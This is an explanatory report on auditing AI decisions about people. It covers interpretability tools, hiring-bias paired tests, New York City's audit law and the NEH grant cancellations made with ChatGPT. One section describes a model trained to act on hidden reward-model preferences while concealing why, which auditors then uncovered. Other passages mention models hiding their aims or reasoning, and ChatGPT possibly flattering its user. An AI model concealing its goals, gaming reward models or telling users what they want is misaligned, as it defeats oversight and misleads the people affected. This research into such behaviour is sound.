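This objective does not require the paragraphs to be true, or even readable. In early experiments, some runs began producing garbled text while the reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both copies on summaries written by Claude, then penalise the verbalizer for moving away from that style.

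The descriptions still contain many false statements, and further training did not make them less common. For a text about Korean history, one description named a historical source that the text never mentioned. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more often true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for themes and checking any conclusion by another method. Each autoencoder also reads only one layer, so it can miss what the model represents in other layers.

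### Identifying a state without explaining it

In October 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, by the philosophers Šekrst and Geld (2026), challenged the idea that these descriptions are explanations. It argues that a description has to identify a state inside the network and explain what that state does, but that training rewards only the identification. Suppose the verbalizer writes of the logistics manager's CV, "Words about looking after a parent; the model is treating the absence as a lack of commitment." The first half identifies the state, and the second half makes a claim about what the state does, which is the part her lawyer cares about.

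The reconstructor may need only the first half. If so, deleting the second half would not lower the FVE, and neither would replacing it with "the model is treating the absence as a sign of maturity". Even if the replacement changes the reconstruction, the FVE depends on how far the new words move the vector, not on whether they are true. An FVE of 0.7 is therefore no evidence that the model counted her absence against her.

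Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time and measured the damage to the reconstruction. Deleting true claims did the most damage on average, but deleting false claims on a related subject did more damage than deleting unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld see this as support for the view that the reconstructor responds to closeness of subject rather than truth. The test also covered only claims about the input text, not claims about what the model was doing with it.

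The best evidence on the other side comes from editing the descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, with a note in its instructions that even numbers would earn a reward. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a direction, and added this direction to the model's activation. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. They conclude that the description had captured something that influenced the choice. (The original behaviour was fragile, and they could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.)

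Šekrst and Geld accept that the state affected the choice, but argue that it could be a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs rather than the belief the description suggests. They also point out that the evidence came from the intervention, not the reconstruction score. This seems right, but it is less damaging than it sounds, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues backed up each of their case studies with another method and present the descriptions as hypotheses. The objection applies more strongly to popular accounts such as Anthropic's own announcement, *natural language autoencoders*, which has a section on "what Claude thinks but doesn't say". Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator might treat such output as testimony.

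Their more serious point is that independent checks are hardest to find where the tool is most needed, such as when a model may be hiding its aims. Checking is easier in hiring. If a description suggests that the gap counted against the applicant, anyone who can run the system can remove the gap from the CV and score it again.

Šekrst and Geld propose that audits record a claim about what a state does only after it passes an intervention test. Reports should also list these claims separately from the identifying part and give the error rate on claims that can be checked. In *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers*, Hao had earlier proposed a tool that would describe what happens between two layers instead of a single state. Its output would be closer to an explanation but would presumably need the same kind of check.

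### Planted flaws and a real one

Researchers can test these tools by hiding a flaw in a model and then trying to find it. Anthropic trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents about an invented study of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. According to the study, all reward models share 52 unusual preferences, such as liking chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal why.

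Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for these supposed biases that was active in all 100 of their test conversations. Suppressing it and several related features reduced the probability of one odd behaviour, adding a second poem about the poem the user had asked for, from about 48% to 12%. The model's habit of recommending chocolate, however, depended mainly on other pathways in the network. The researchers also knew in advance what they were looking for, which an auditor would not.

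Fraser-Taliente and colleagues set a harder test, in which an AI agent that did not know about the planted flaw had to find its underlying cause. With a natural language autoencoder, the agent could succeed without seeing any training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help, whichever other tools the agent had. They revealed a feature for chocolate in recipes, but not the general aim of pleasing reward models.

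In one version of the test, the agent could search the collection of documents that contained the invented study. It often searched for "reward model" and found the study almost immediately, and the natural language autoencoder added nothing to this much simpler method. The autoencoder also did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that the agent discovered. Its success depended on the choice of layer as well. The output mentioned reward models when the autoencoder was for a layer just before the middle of the model, but not when it was for a layer two-thirds of the way through.

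The researchers also traced a flaw that nobody had planted. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared in the user's message, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". They suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer in the original language, and they found such examples in the data.

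This is probably the most encouraging result for anyone worried about hiring, because the tool revealed that the model had inferred a person's background from very little evidence, without anyone asking about nationality. But the confirmation came from the training data, which outsiders rarely see.

### From full explanations to monitoring

The large laboratories have become less ambitious about explaining whole models. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team was moving away from reverse-engineering networks and towards solving specific problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports a similar shift at Anthropic, where the team now concentrates on detecting unwanted behaviour and tracing its causes. One reason is that newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey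 notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so written reasoning may become a poorer record of how a model reached a decision.

Banks are also interested in monitoring. *Beyond the black box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2026) discusses mechanistic interpretability for language models in finance. *Barclays built a system to spot AI agents that might go rogue* (Mannix, 2026) describes a research setup at the bank that reads the internal states of AI agents and flags those about to do something risky. The podcast *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability* (Cesa and Cardona Castellanos, 2026) also presents the two Barclays researchers' work as a way to monitor AI. Some false leads are tolerable for a monitoring team, as they are for a developer looking for shortcuts, but not for someone who has been refused a loan.

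### One rejected applicant

Suppose an expert working for the logistics manager obtains the weights of the exact model that scored her, the prompt, and the text of her CV as the model received it. The easiest useful analysis would be to train a probe to find a direction associated with family care, suppress that direction, and score the CV again. This takes labelled CVs and modest computing power. If her score rose from 2.1 to 3.4, the expert would have evidence that something in that direction had lowered it. The direction might also carry information about career gaps in general, or about being a woman, so the expert would have to repeat the test with probes for those.

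An attribution graph would take far more work. Someone would first have to train a transcoder for the model, and a specialist would then have to interpret a graph that explains a single token, such as the "2" in "2.1". Researchers measured the success rate of about a quarter on prompts they chose themselves, and her CV is probably longer and messier than most of those. If the model wrote a paragraph of reasoning before the score, the graph might trace the score mainly to that paragraph, and the specialist would need more graphs to explain the paragraph.

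A natural language autoencoder would be easier to read, but it writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 1,000-token CV would take about half a million tokens. After an initial training stage, training one for an open model with 27 billion weights took Fraser-Taliente and colleagues a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. They have released trained versions for several open models. These may also work on a vendor's fine-tuned copy, although the researchers did not study this carefully.

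The descriptions might repeatedly mention her absence, or something nobody had thought of, such as her age or first language. The expert could then edit the CV to test whether that detail affected the decision. This test does not require access to the weights, and a tribunal would find it much easier to follow.

Access to the model's weights is likely to be the first obstacle. If a vendor built the screening software on an open model, the vendor has the weights and could give them to an expert. If the vendor rents a commercial model, only that model's developer could do the analysis or let someone else do it, and the developer may know nothing about the applicant or the job.

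## What can an outside auditor learn from testing inputs and outputs?

An auditor who can't get a model's weights can still change a document and see whether the decision changes. To test for racial bias, the auditor can submit two copies of a CV that differ only in the name. If the decisions differ in one direction over thousands of pairs, the names must be responsible. Economists ran tests like this on human recruiters long before transformer models existed. For a 2004 study, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent invented CVs to employers in Boston and Chicago, and those with White-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

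Testing people this way is laborious. A recruiter who receives the same CV twice under two names will notice, and Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 applications for their 2022 study of 108 large American companies. A language model that handles each application separately has no memory of the first copy, and the auditor can write the altered version in ordinary English. In these respects, text-based systems are easier to audit than people often assume.

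### Counting the pairs that differ

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran a paired test on fourteen language models. They took 6,006 real adverts for entry-level jobs and invented four pairs of candidates for each, for a total of 24,024 pairs. The candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. The prompt told the model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview.

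The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, gave both candidates the same answer in 22,628 pairs. It accepted only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443. The gap is therefore

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

McNemar's test checks whether chance could have produced this. It uses only the 1,396 pairs with different answers, which should split about evenly, 698 each way, if the model has no overall preference. With b and c as the two counts, the statistic is

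χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 186

A value above 3.84 would occur by chance only one time in twenty, so 186 is almost certainly not due to chance. The formula assumes that the pairs are independent, but four pairs built on the same advert aren't fully independent. Gao and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with each advert as a single unit and reached the same conclusion. Kline, Rose and Walters had found a gap of 1.6 points among human recruiters, so GPT-3.5-turbo was, if anything, slightly worse.

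Of the thirteen later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. Two of the nine results are no longer statistically significant after a correction for testing fourteen models. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve later models tested for gender bias favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. Arcuschin and colleagues found preferences in the same direction when they looked for biases that models' outputs don't mention. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' attempts to remove bias in the later stages of training first overshot and then improved, but their experiment doesn't test this explanation.

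Names can also affect a model's answers when the gap is near zero. Every later model gave different answers in at least 547 pairs, including the four with no clear gap, where the differences in the two directions nearly cancelled out. Llama-3.1-8B gave different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of all pairs. Its gap of 3.01 points implies that about 2,180 of these favoured the Black-named candidate and about 1,460 the White-named one. A regulator comparing groups would mostly be interested in the difference between those two numbers, while a rejected applicant would care about all 3,643 pairs.

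### Clues that remain without a name

An employer might respond to such results by deleting names from CVs. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested whether that is enough. They generated 100 nameless CVs for real job adverts in Singapore, then added languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies that suggested the candidate's ethnicity and sex. One version might list Malay and volunteering at a mosque, and another Mandarin and building custom PCs. They made five versions of each CV for every combination of four ethnic groups and two sexes, which gave 4,000 altered CVs, or 4,100 with the originals.

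Language models could easily tell the groups apart. Gemini 3 Flash identified ethnicity with an F1 of 0.97 when the CV included all the added lines, and did nearly as well with languages alone. Without any of the lines, its F1 was 0.13. Identifying sex depended more on other clues, with an F1 of 0.47 for languages alone, 0.77 once the CV also listed activities, and 0.98 with all the lines. An employer could hide most of the ethnic signal by deleting languages, but this would also remove a real qualification for some jobs, and the hobbies would still indicate sex.

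Tan and colleagues then had 18 models score every CV from 1 to 100. The 41 versions for each job had identical qualifications, so every group should have had a top-scoring CV for every job. On average, a group had one for only about 30% of jobs. Chinese men did best overall and Malay women did worst. When the models instead compared each marked CV directly with the unmarked one, Chinese men again did best, but Indian candidates did worst.

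The ranking of the groups was similar across male-dominated, female-dominated and neutral occupations, which suggests that the models were not just responding to lines relevant to the work, such as a robotics club that may indicate technical ability. Tan and colleagues also compared CVs that differed only in the stated language, although none of the adverts asked for a language. The Chinese-associated CV won most often in all four models they tried. They deliberately used strong stereotypes, so their results show how models can react to such clues, but not how often real applicants lose out because of them.

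Dialect can have a similar effect. A 2025 study by Rao and colleagues, as described by Tan and colleagues, found that language models were biased against Indian interview transcripts compared with British ones, and that linguistic features accounted for the difference. Dialect is harder to test than a name because the auditor has to rewrite whole sentences, which can change the facts as well as the style. This happened in some of Priest's rewritten complaints.

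### The wording of the job advert

Paired tests usually change only the applicant's document, but in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), Kitahara and Yamaguchi of the Japanese company Recruit changed the job advert instead. They asked six small models to rate, from 1 to 10, how strongly they would recommend the job to a candidate. Each job had one advert with inclusive phrases such as "equal employment opportunity" and another with phrases such as "seamless cultural fit", which earlier research had linked to the exclusion of outsiders.

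| Candidate's stated race | Inclusive advert | "Cultural fit" advert |
|---|---|---|
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 |
| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 |
| Asian American | 8.26 | 6.69 |
| Hispanic | 8.38 | 6.41 |

An auditor who used only the inclusive adverts would report that the models favoured Black candidates over White ones by 1.29 points. An auditor who used only the "cultural fit" adverts would find a difference of 0.09 points and might well report no bias. Both results would be correct, but neither auditor would see that switching from the inclusive adverts to the "cultural fit" ones lowers Black candidates' scores by 2.2 points and White candidates' scores by only 1.0.

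Women's average rating was 6.72 for adverts with words like "competitive" and "decisive", and 7.53 for adverts with words like "collaborative" and "supportive". Men's averages were 6.85 and 7.11, a difference that could be chance. The two kinds of advert also had different job titles, but the difference for women remained when Kitahara and Yamaguchi removed the titles. The largest of the six models has only 8 billion weights, and the profiles stated race and sex outright, so the effects may be different in a large model that has to infer race and sex from a CV.

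### Why results don't carry over

The result of a paired test belongs to the exact system that the auditor tested. Even models from the same company can behave differently, as these results from Gao and colleagues show:

| Model | Released | Gap in favour of White names (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 (no clear gap) |
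| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | November 2024 | −0.16 (no clear gap) |

An employer that switched from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o-mini would have reversed the direction of the bias, so an audit done before the switch would have been misleading afterwards. Tan and colleagues also found no clear relation between the number of weights in a model and its bias, so an auditor can't rely on a model's size to predict its bias.

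Changing the prompt can also change the decision. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested whether seven models from 2023 would hire a candidate, with and without an instruction to give reasons. The instruction made the models 15% to 40% less likely to hire, depending on how the CV indicated gender and on the rest of the prompt. An employer who added it to make one of these systems more transparent would also have made the system stricter. Current models may react less.

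Asking a model for reasons doesn't reliably reduce bias either. In the Singapore experiment, it increased the average gap between the best-treated and worst-treated groups from 6.5 to 7.2 percentage points in direct comparisons, and from 6.3 to 7.2 in scoring. Some models improved while others got worse, and the overall tendency was not statistically significant. It therefore seems safest for an auditor to test each model with the prompt the employer uses.

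The choice of question can also change the result. Gerszberg and colleagues found that, on average across all seven models, women were 14% more likely to be hired than men with the same CV. But when they asked how much to pay the candidate, five of the models offered women less. An auditor who tested only hiring decisions would have concluded that the models favoured women.

### Identical requests, different answers

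A model can give different answers even when the prompt and the CV stay the same. Programs that generate text often choose each token at random, according to its probability. A setting called temperature, written T, controls how random the choice is:

P(token i) = e^(sᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ/T)

The temperature T divides each token's score sᵢ before the softmax is applied. Suppose "shortlist" scores 0.4 and "reject" scores 1.6. At a temperature of 1, the model shortlists the candidate 23% of the time, and two runs on the same CV disagree about 36% of the time. At 0.5, it shortlists her 8% of the time. At 0, the program always takes the highest-scoring token, so she is always rejected.

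A temperature of 0 doesn't guarantee identical answers, because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the result. If a calculator rounded every result to a whole number, adding 1,000 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right would give 1,000, but adding the two small numbers first would give 1,001. A provider's servers process many customers' requests together, and the order of the additions can depend on how busy the servers are. The differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two have almost the same score. Answers may also change because the provider has updated the model without changing its name.

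Tan and colleagues found very little variation between runs at a temperature of 0. But if GPT-3.5-turbo were only as consistent in hiring as GPT-4o-mini was with Priest's complaints (97.2%), about 670 of the 24,024 pairs would get different answers even with the same name on both CVs. That is nearly half of the 1,396 differences that Gao and colleagues counted, though the comparison is rough because the two tasks differ. Random variation should favour each side about equally, so it can't explain a split of 953 to 443. It does make a single pair with different answers weak evidence that the name mattered, unless the auditor submits both versions several times.

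### New York City's audit law

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results, tell candidates at least ten business days in advance which characteristics the tool will assess, and answer written requests about the type and source of the data within 30 days. The employer doesn't have to tell candidates their scores or the reasons for them.

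The required audit is not a paired test. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023), from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, tells auditors to calculate how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group. The auditor then compares the groups:

Impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

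If the software shortlists 30% of men and 20% of women, the ratio for women is 0.67. Under the "four-fifths rule" in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but doesn't set a minimum.

An impact ratio compares selection rates among real applicants, whose qualifications differ, so the ratio alone can't prove bias or rule it out. If GPT-3.5-turbo had accepted 50% of the White-named candidates, it would have accepted 47.9% of the Black-named ones, for a ratio of 0.96. That is well above the four-fifths threshold, even though the paired test clearly shows that the model favoured White names.

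For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The paper *Local Law 144* (2023) argues that this measure can't reliably detect bias because it leaves out the rest of the distribution. Suppose the median score is 2.5 and half the men and half the women score above it, which gives a perfect ratio of 1. If recruiters open only applications that score above 3, and 40% of men but 10% of women score that high, a woman's application is a quarter as likely to be opened as a man's.

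Combining results from different jobs can also hide a disparity within one of them. Suppose 100 Black and 100 White candidates apply for warehouse jobs, and the tool selects 50 Black and 35 White candidates. Another 100 of each apply for finance jobs, and it selects 20 Black and 35 White candidates. The tool has selected 70 candidates from each group, so the ratio of Black to White selection rates is 1 overall, but it is only 0.57 in finance. Sarah Bana, who co-wrote a study of four million real job applications, said her team had found roughly this pattern (Dunham, 2026, *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*).

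*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2026) examined decisions by tools from a single vendor, pymetrics. The tools had an adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.62% of positions. These positions received 25.87% of all applications from Black applicants, and 30.70% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. Pymetrics is known for assessing people through computer games rather than CVs, so these figures are evidence about audits rather than language models.

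Auditors may also lack the data they need. The rule generally requires audits to use records of the tool's past use, but *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that employers may not have recorded candidates' sex or race. Auditors are also allowed to leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, according to the National Law Review. The law doesn't require checks for bias by age or against people who took time off work to care for a parent.

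### How well the city enforces it

Employers published only nineteen audits in the first six months of New York City's AI hiring law, according to a count by Groves and colleagues cited in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024). The count doesn't show how many employers broke the law, because it may not apply to many of them. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that the rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on it exclusively, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human judgement. An employer who treats the tool's score as one factor among several may not need an audit.

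In June 2025, the department's commissioner told the city council that the department had not received a significant number of complaints. She added that it was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law when it passed (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, found another likely reason for the lack of complaints. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's hotline to complain about hiring software, 75% of the calls never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer (Timko and Schmidt, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*).

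In a December 2025 report, the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. All 32 had published an audit, so the comparison leaves out employers that should have published one but didn't.

The department fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations and agreed to consult the city's technology office more often, but it declined to investigate why there were so few complaints or to set up a process for finding unreported violations. Enforcement may now become stricter under a new commissioner, Sam Levine. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm's November warning to clients, reports that the department has more money and staff, a new research division, and a growing interest in algorithmic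 decisions.

### From a group to one applicant

Better enforcement would give the public more reliable figures about groups, but those figures wouldn't show whether bias changed the decision in an individual case. Suppose GPT-3.5-turbo had rejected half of the 24,024 Black-named candidates, or 12,012 people. A White name would have changed the answer for 953 of them, or about 8%. Even with overwhelming evidence that the model was biased, the name probably made no difference for a rejected candidate picked at random.

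The test also doesn't show why those 953 got a different answer. The model may have reacted to race, to the social class a name suggests, or to how common the name is. The audit offers no explanation for the other 11,059. A candidate could learn more if someone reran her application with a different name, but only with the same model version, prompt and advert.

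## Where does a text-processing pipeline lose track of how a decision was made?

Rerunning an application with one detail changed requires the exact text that reached the model, which the organisation may not have kept. That text may also be several steps removed from anything the applicant said or wrote.

Suppose a man claims a disability benefit. An assessor phones him, and he says, "I can't do the stairs most days." Software transcribes the call, and a second program shortens the transcript to a paragraph. A prompt asks a language model whether he meets the rule on mobility, and the answer goes into a spreadsheet with several hundred others. A manager approves the spreadsheet, and the man gets a letter of refusal. Something can go missing at every stage, and for every stage there is a record that would preserve it:

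| Stage | What can go missing | Record that would preserve it |
|---|---|---|
| Phone assessment | Anything the assessor didn't ask about | Audio of the call, list of questions |
| Transcription or translation | "Can't" becomes "can" | Audio, raw transcript, name and version of the software |
| Summary | "Most days" disappears | Full transcript, stored with the summary |
| Prompt | What "meets the rule" was supposed to mean | Exact wording, with the date of every change |
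| Model output | Reasoning, and how close the decision was | Complete output, model version, settings such as temperature |
| Spreadsheet | Everything except "No" | Every version of the file, with the author of each edit |
| Human sign-off | Whether the manager read anything | Log of what the manager opened and changed |
| Letter | The real ground for the refusal | Copy of the letter, linked to the other records |

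Software already produces most of these records, but organisations then overwrite or delete them. Keeping them carries some risk, because recorded conversations about people's health can leak, but without them nobody can check the decision later.

Methods for explaining a model start in the middle of this chain, with the text the model receives. If the transcript has "can" instead of "can't", even a perfectly faithful explanation will be that the model refused the claim because the man can do the stairs, when in fact he can't. Replaying ten seconds of the call would reveal the mistake without any access to the model.

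### Five steps at 95%

Small error rates add up. If five steps each handle a case correctly 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

Out of 10,000 claimants, about 2,260 would have at least one mistake in their case. An auditor who tested only the language model would report that it was right 95% of the time.

Errors in a real pipeline are unlikely to be fully independent. If a bad phone line caused every later step to fail on the same cases, 95% of cases would still be free of errors, compared with 75% if no two errors fell on the same case. The 77% figure, which assumes independence, is therefore close to the worst possible result for five such steps. Many errors are also harmless, such as a misspelt street name. But the same arithmetic applies to the records. An organisation that can find each of five records 95% of the time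 may be able to reconstruct only 77% of its decisions in full.

### Notes about a family, written by someone else

In child welfare, a caseworker usually writes the text about a family, so the family doesn't choose the words. Case notes describe home visits, phone calls, missed appointments and court dates, along with the caseworker's impressions, often over months or years.

The comparison with the WARM risk form showed that these notes can contain context that a form leaves out. But they give only one side's view of it. *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems* (Saxena, Moon and colleagues, 2023) analysed case notes and found that parents were heavily watched and had little influence over decisions. It concluded that the child-welfare system itself put families at risk, and warned against using the notes in text-processing systems because of their biases and gaps.

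Frequent visits alone can make a family look worse in its case file. Suppose a caseworker finds something to criticise on one visit in ten. Over six months, a family that gets two visits a week will collect about five critical entries, while a family that gets one visit a month will probably collect none or one. A model that processes both files could easily treat the difference as a sign of danger, even if the two homes are identical.

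In *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare*, Moon, Saxena and colleagues (2024) tested whether caseworkers' notes improve predictions. They trained classifiers on a US agency's data, with and without the notes, to predict how children's cases would end, for example with a return to their birth parents. The classifiers could not predict these outcomes from the notes. The agency's risk scores also failed to predict outcomes for children who did not return to their parents. Moon and colleagues did find useful context in the notes, and they suggest using it to study how agencies work instead of to score families. A current language model might extract more from the same text than their classifiers did, but it would still lack any information the caseworker didn't write down.

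In *Examining risks of racial biases in NLP tools for child protective services*, Field, Coston and colleagues (2023) found little evidence that predictions based on case notes would increase racial disparities. They found clearer problems in tools that seem less risky. Programs that pick out names in a text showed consistent racial disparities, and programs that work out which words refer to the same person showed possible ones. An agency might use tools like these to list relatives who could take in a child. If the program misses a grandmother's name, she won't be on the list, and an audit of the agency's decisions won't find the mistake because nobody made a decision about her.

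### Summaries of asylum interviews

In 2025, the UK Home Office published *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process*, a rare official evaluation of the summary stage. One of the tools it tested summarises transcripts of asylum interviews for the officials who decide the claims. The tool saved an average of 23 minutes per case, but 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript, and the Home Office removed them from the pilot. Fewer than half of the users who answered a survey said the tool gave them the correct information.

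The references let an official trace a sentence in the summary back to the applicant's own answer. Without them, checking a summary means reading the whole transcript, which uses up the time the tool was supposed to save. Errors can also be especially harmful here because officials often judge whether an asylum seeker is telling the truth by comparing different accounts of the same events. A wrong date in a summary can make it look as if the applicant gave contradictory accounts when they didn't.

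### How ChatGPT sorted humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a US federal agency that funds historians, museums, libraries and writers. In early April 2025, the government cancelled more than 1,400 of its grants, worth over $100 million, using ChatGPT to help choose which ones. Judge Colleen McMahon reconstructed the process in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) from emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony that grant holders and scholarly associations had obtained by suing.

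NEH grants normally pass through panels of experts, staff recommendations and a national council before they reach the agency's chair. Adam Wolfson, a senior official who had worked there for about two decades, could recall only a couple of grants being terminated, because the recipients had broken the terms.

In early 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to end funding for "DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), "environmental justice" and "gender ideology". Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) rated each grant awarded since January 2021 as high, medium, low or "not applicable" for its connection to these subjects. In March, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, two men in their twenties, arrived from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a body in the president's office. Neither had ever administered grants or assessed humanities projects. Fox had already searched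 the grant descriptions for what he called "detection codes", including "tribal", "immigrants", "gay" and "melting pot", and had sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

The first big loss of information came from the choice of text. Fox and Cavanaugh worked from the size of each grant, the amount still unpaid and the short project descriptions in a spreadsheet. They did not open the applications, the experts' reviews or the projects' websites. Cavanaugh testified that he considered the descriptions thorough.

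Fox then used ChatGPT to look for DEI in grants that NEH staff had rated "not applicable". The American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), one of the plaintiffs, counts 1,162 descriptions that he submitted. The prompt began with the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" It also included the instructions "Respond factually in less than 120 characters" and then "Begin with ‘Yes.’ or ‘No.’ followed by a brief explanation." ACLS's list of court exhibits includes another sentence from the prompt, which McMahon does not quote: "Do not use ‘this initiative’ or ‘this description’ in your response."

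This prompt could hardly have produced a careful judgement. Fox did not define DEI, and he admitted that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood the term. The words "at all" meant that almost any project about people could count, since almost all of them relate in some way to diversity or inclusion. The limit of 120 characters allowed only about twenty words. The prompt also required the verdict first, so the explanation can't have influenced it.

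The historical study *How the City Became Plastic*, for example, described how the plastics industry persuaded American cities to rewrite their building codes between 1950 and 1980. ChatGPT answered "Yes" and added the tag "#DEI". It explained that the industry had influenced officials to favour plastics, which has nothing to do with diversity, equity or inclusion.

Another grant would have paid the Boston Symphony Orchestra to digitise decaying tapes of Boston Pops radio concerts from 1958 to 1979. ChatGPT classified this as DEI because preserving the recordings would share "valuable cultural heritage". McMahon pointed out that the recordings included many performances of John Philip Sousa's patriotic marches.

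The answer about plastics also shows why the exact prompt is worth keeping. The answer is nearly 180 characters long, well over the limit, and begins with "This description", a phrase that the prompt in ACLS's list forbids. Either ChatGPT ignored both instructions, or Fox used more than one version of the prompt. To rerun the process, an investigator would need to know which, as well as the model version and settings. McMahon's opinion mentions neither the model version nor the settings.

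ChatGPT gave opposite answers about two projects involving veterans. One would have held discussions on the experiences of Chinese American veterans, and ChatGPT labelled it DEI because it recognised their contributions. The other would have held discussions of war literature for veterans and active soldiers, with separate forums for the West Texas community. ChatGPT answered "No" because the project "focuses on veterans". McMahon concluded that the difference between the two was race. The pair is a weak experiment because the descriptions differ in many other ways, and an auditor would want to change only the word "Chinese" and ask again. But the answers support McMahon's conclusion fairly clearly, as does Fox's testimony about other grants. He agreed with ChatGPT that a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, in which white attackers killed Black people in Louisiana in 1873, was DEI because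 it focused on "a singular race".

McMahon also suggested that ChatGPT may have inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them to please him. Language models sometimes give answers that match what users seem to want, but nobody tested this explanation in the case. A simple first test would be to rerun the descriptions with a neutral question and a definition of DEI.

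### From the spreadsheet to the notice

Fox pasted ChatGPT's explanations word for word into spreadsheets under the heading "DEI Rationale", next to a column that said "Yes" or "No". According to ACLS, he also marked "Yes" for every grant that NEH staff had flagged as at risk of promoting DEI or gender ideology, which erased the staff's distinction between high, medium and low risk. There was no evidence that Fox ever read one of ChatGPT's explanations, disagreed with it and spared the grant.

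The final lists went to Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman. Nobody told him that ChatGPT had written the rationales, and he later testified that he didn't consider AI an appropriate tool for the job. He did notice that some of the rationales made no sense. On 1 April, he wrote to Fox that grants should continue wherever the rationale showed no connection to DEI, but conceded that "it's your decision on whether to discontinue funding any of the projects". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. Their lists marked about 1,477 grants for cancellation, and only about 40 of the grants awarded under President Biden survived.

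DOGE staff wrote the termination notices, typed McDonald's name at the bottom and sent them from an address outside the NEH's official system. They told recipients that their grant no longer served the agency's needs and priorities, that it failed to comply with the grant agreement, and that the NEH was moving its funding "in a new direction in furtherance of the President’s agenda". The notices mentioned neither DEI nor ChatGPT. Fox reported that by the night of 3 April, 1,208 of the 1,220 notices to organisations had gone out.

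A recipient who wanted to object would have had to argue about compliance or the president's agenda. The Boston Symphony Orchestra could have rebutted the reason in the spreadsheet in a sentence or two, but its notice didn't mention that reason. Seven weeks later, DOGE announced on X that future NEH grants would go to "non-DEI, pro-America causes", which revealed more about the reason than the notices had.

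### What the lawsuit uncovered

The plaintiffs sued in May 2025. A federal agency defending a decision in court normally has to hand over the documents behind it. The government first produced 27 documents, by McMahon's count. They included no criteria for choosing grants, no record of who had applied any criteria, and no sign that anyone had used keywords or ChatGPT.

In December 2025, McMahon ruled that this record was incomplete and ordered the government to supplement it. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, the missing material included the review's central spreadsheet, which officials from several agencies could edit. The government produced about 3,700 more documents in January 2026 but withheld 96, claiming legal privilege. McMahon ordered it to hand those over too. Also in January, the plaintiffs'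 lawyers questioned Fox, Cavanaugh, McDonald and Wolfson under oath.

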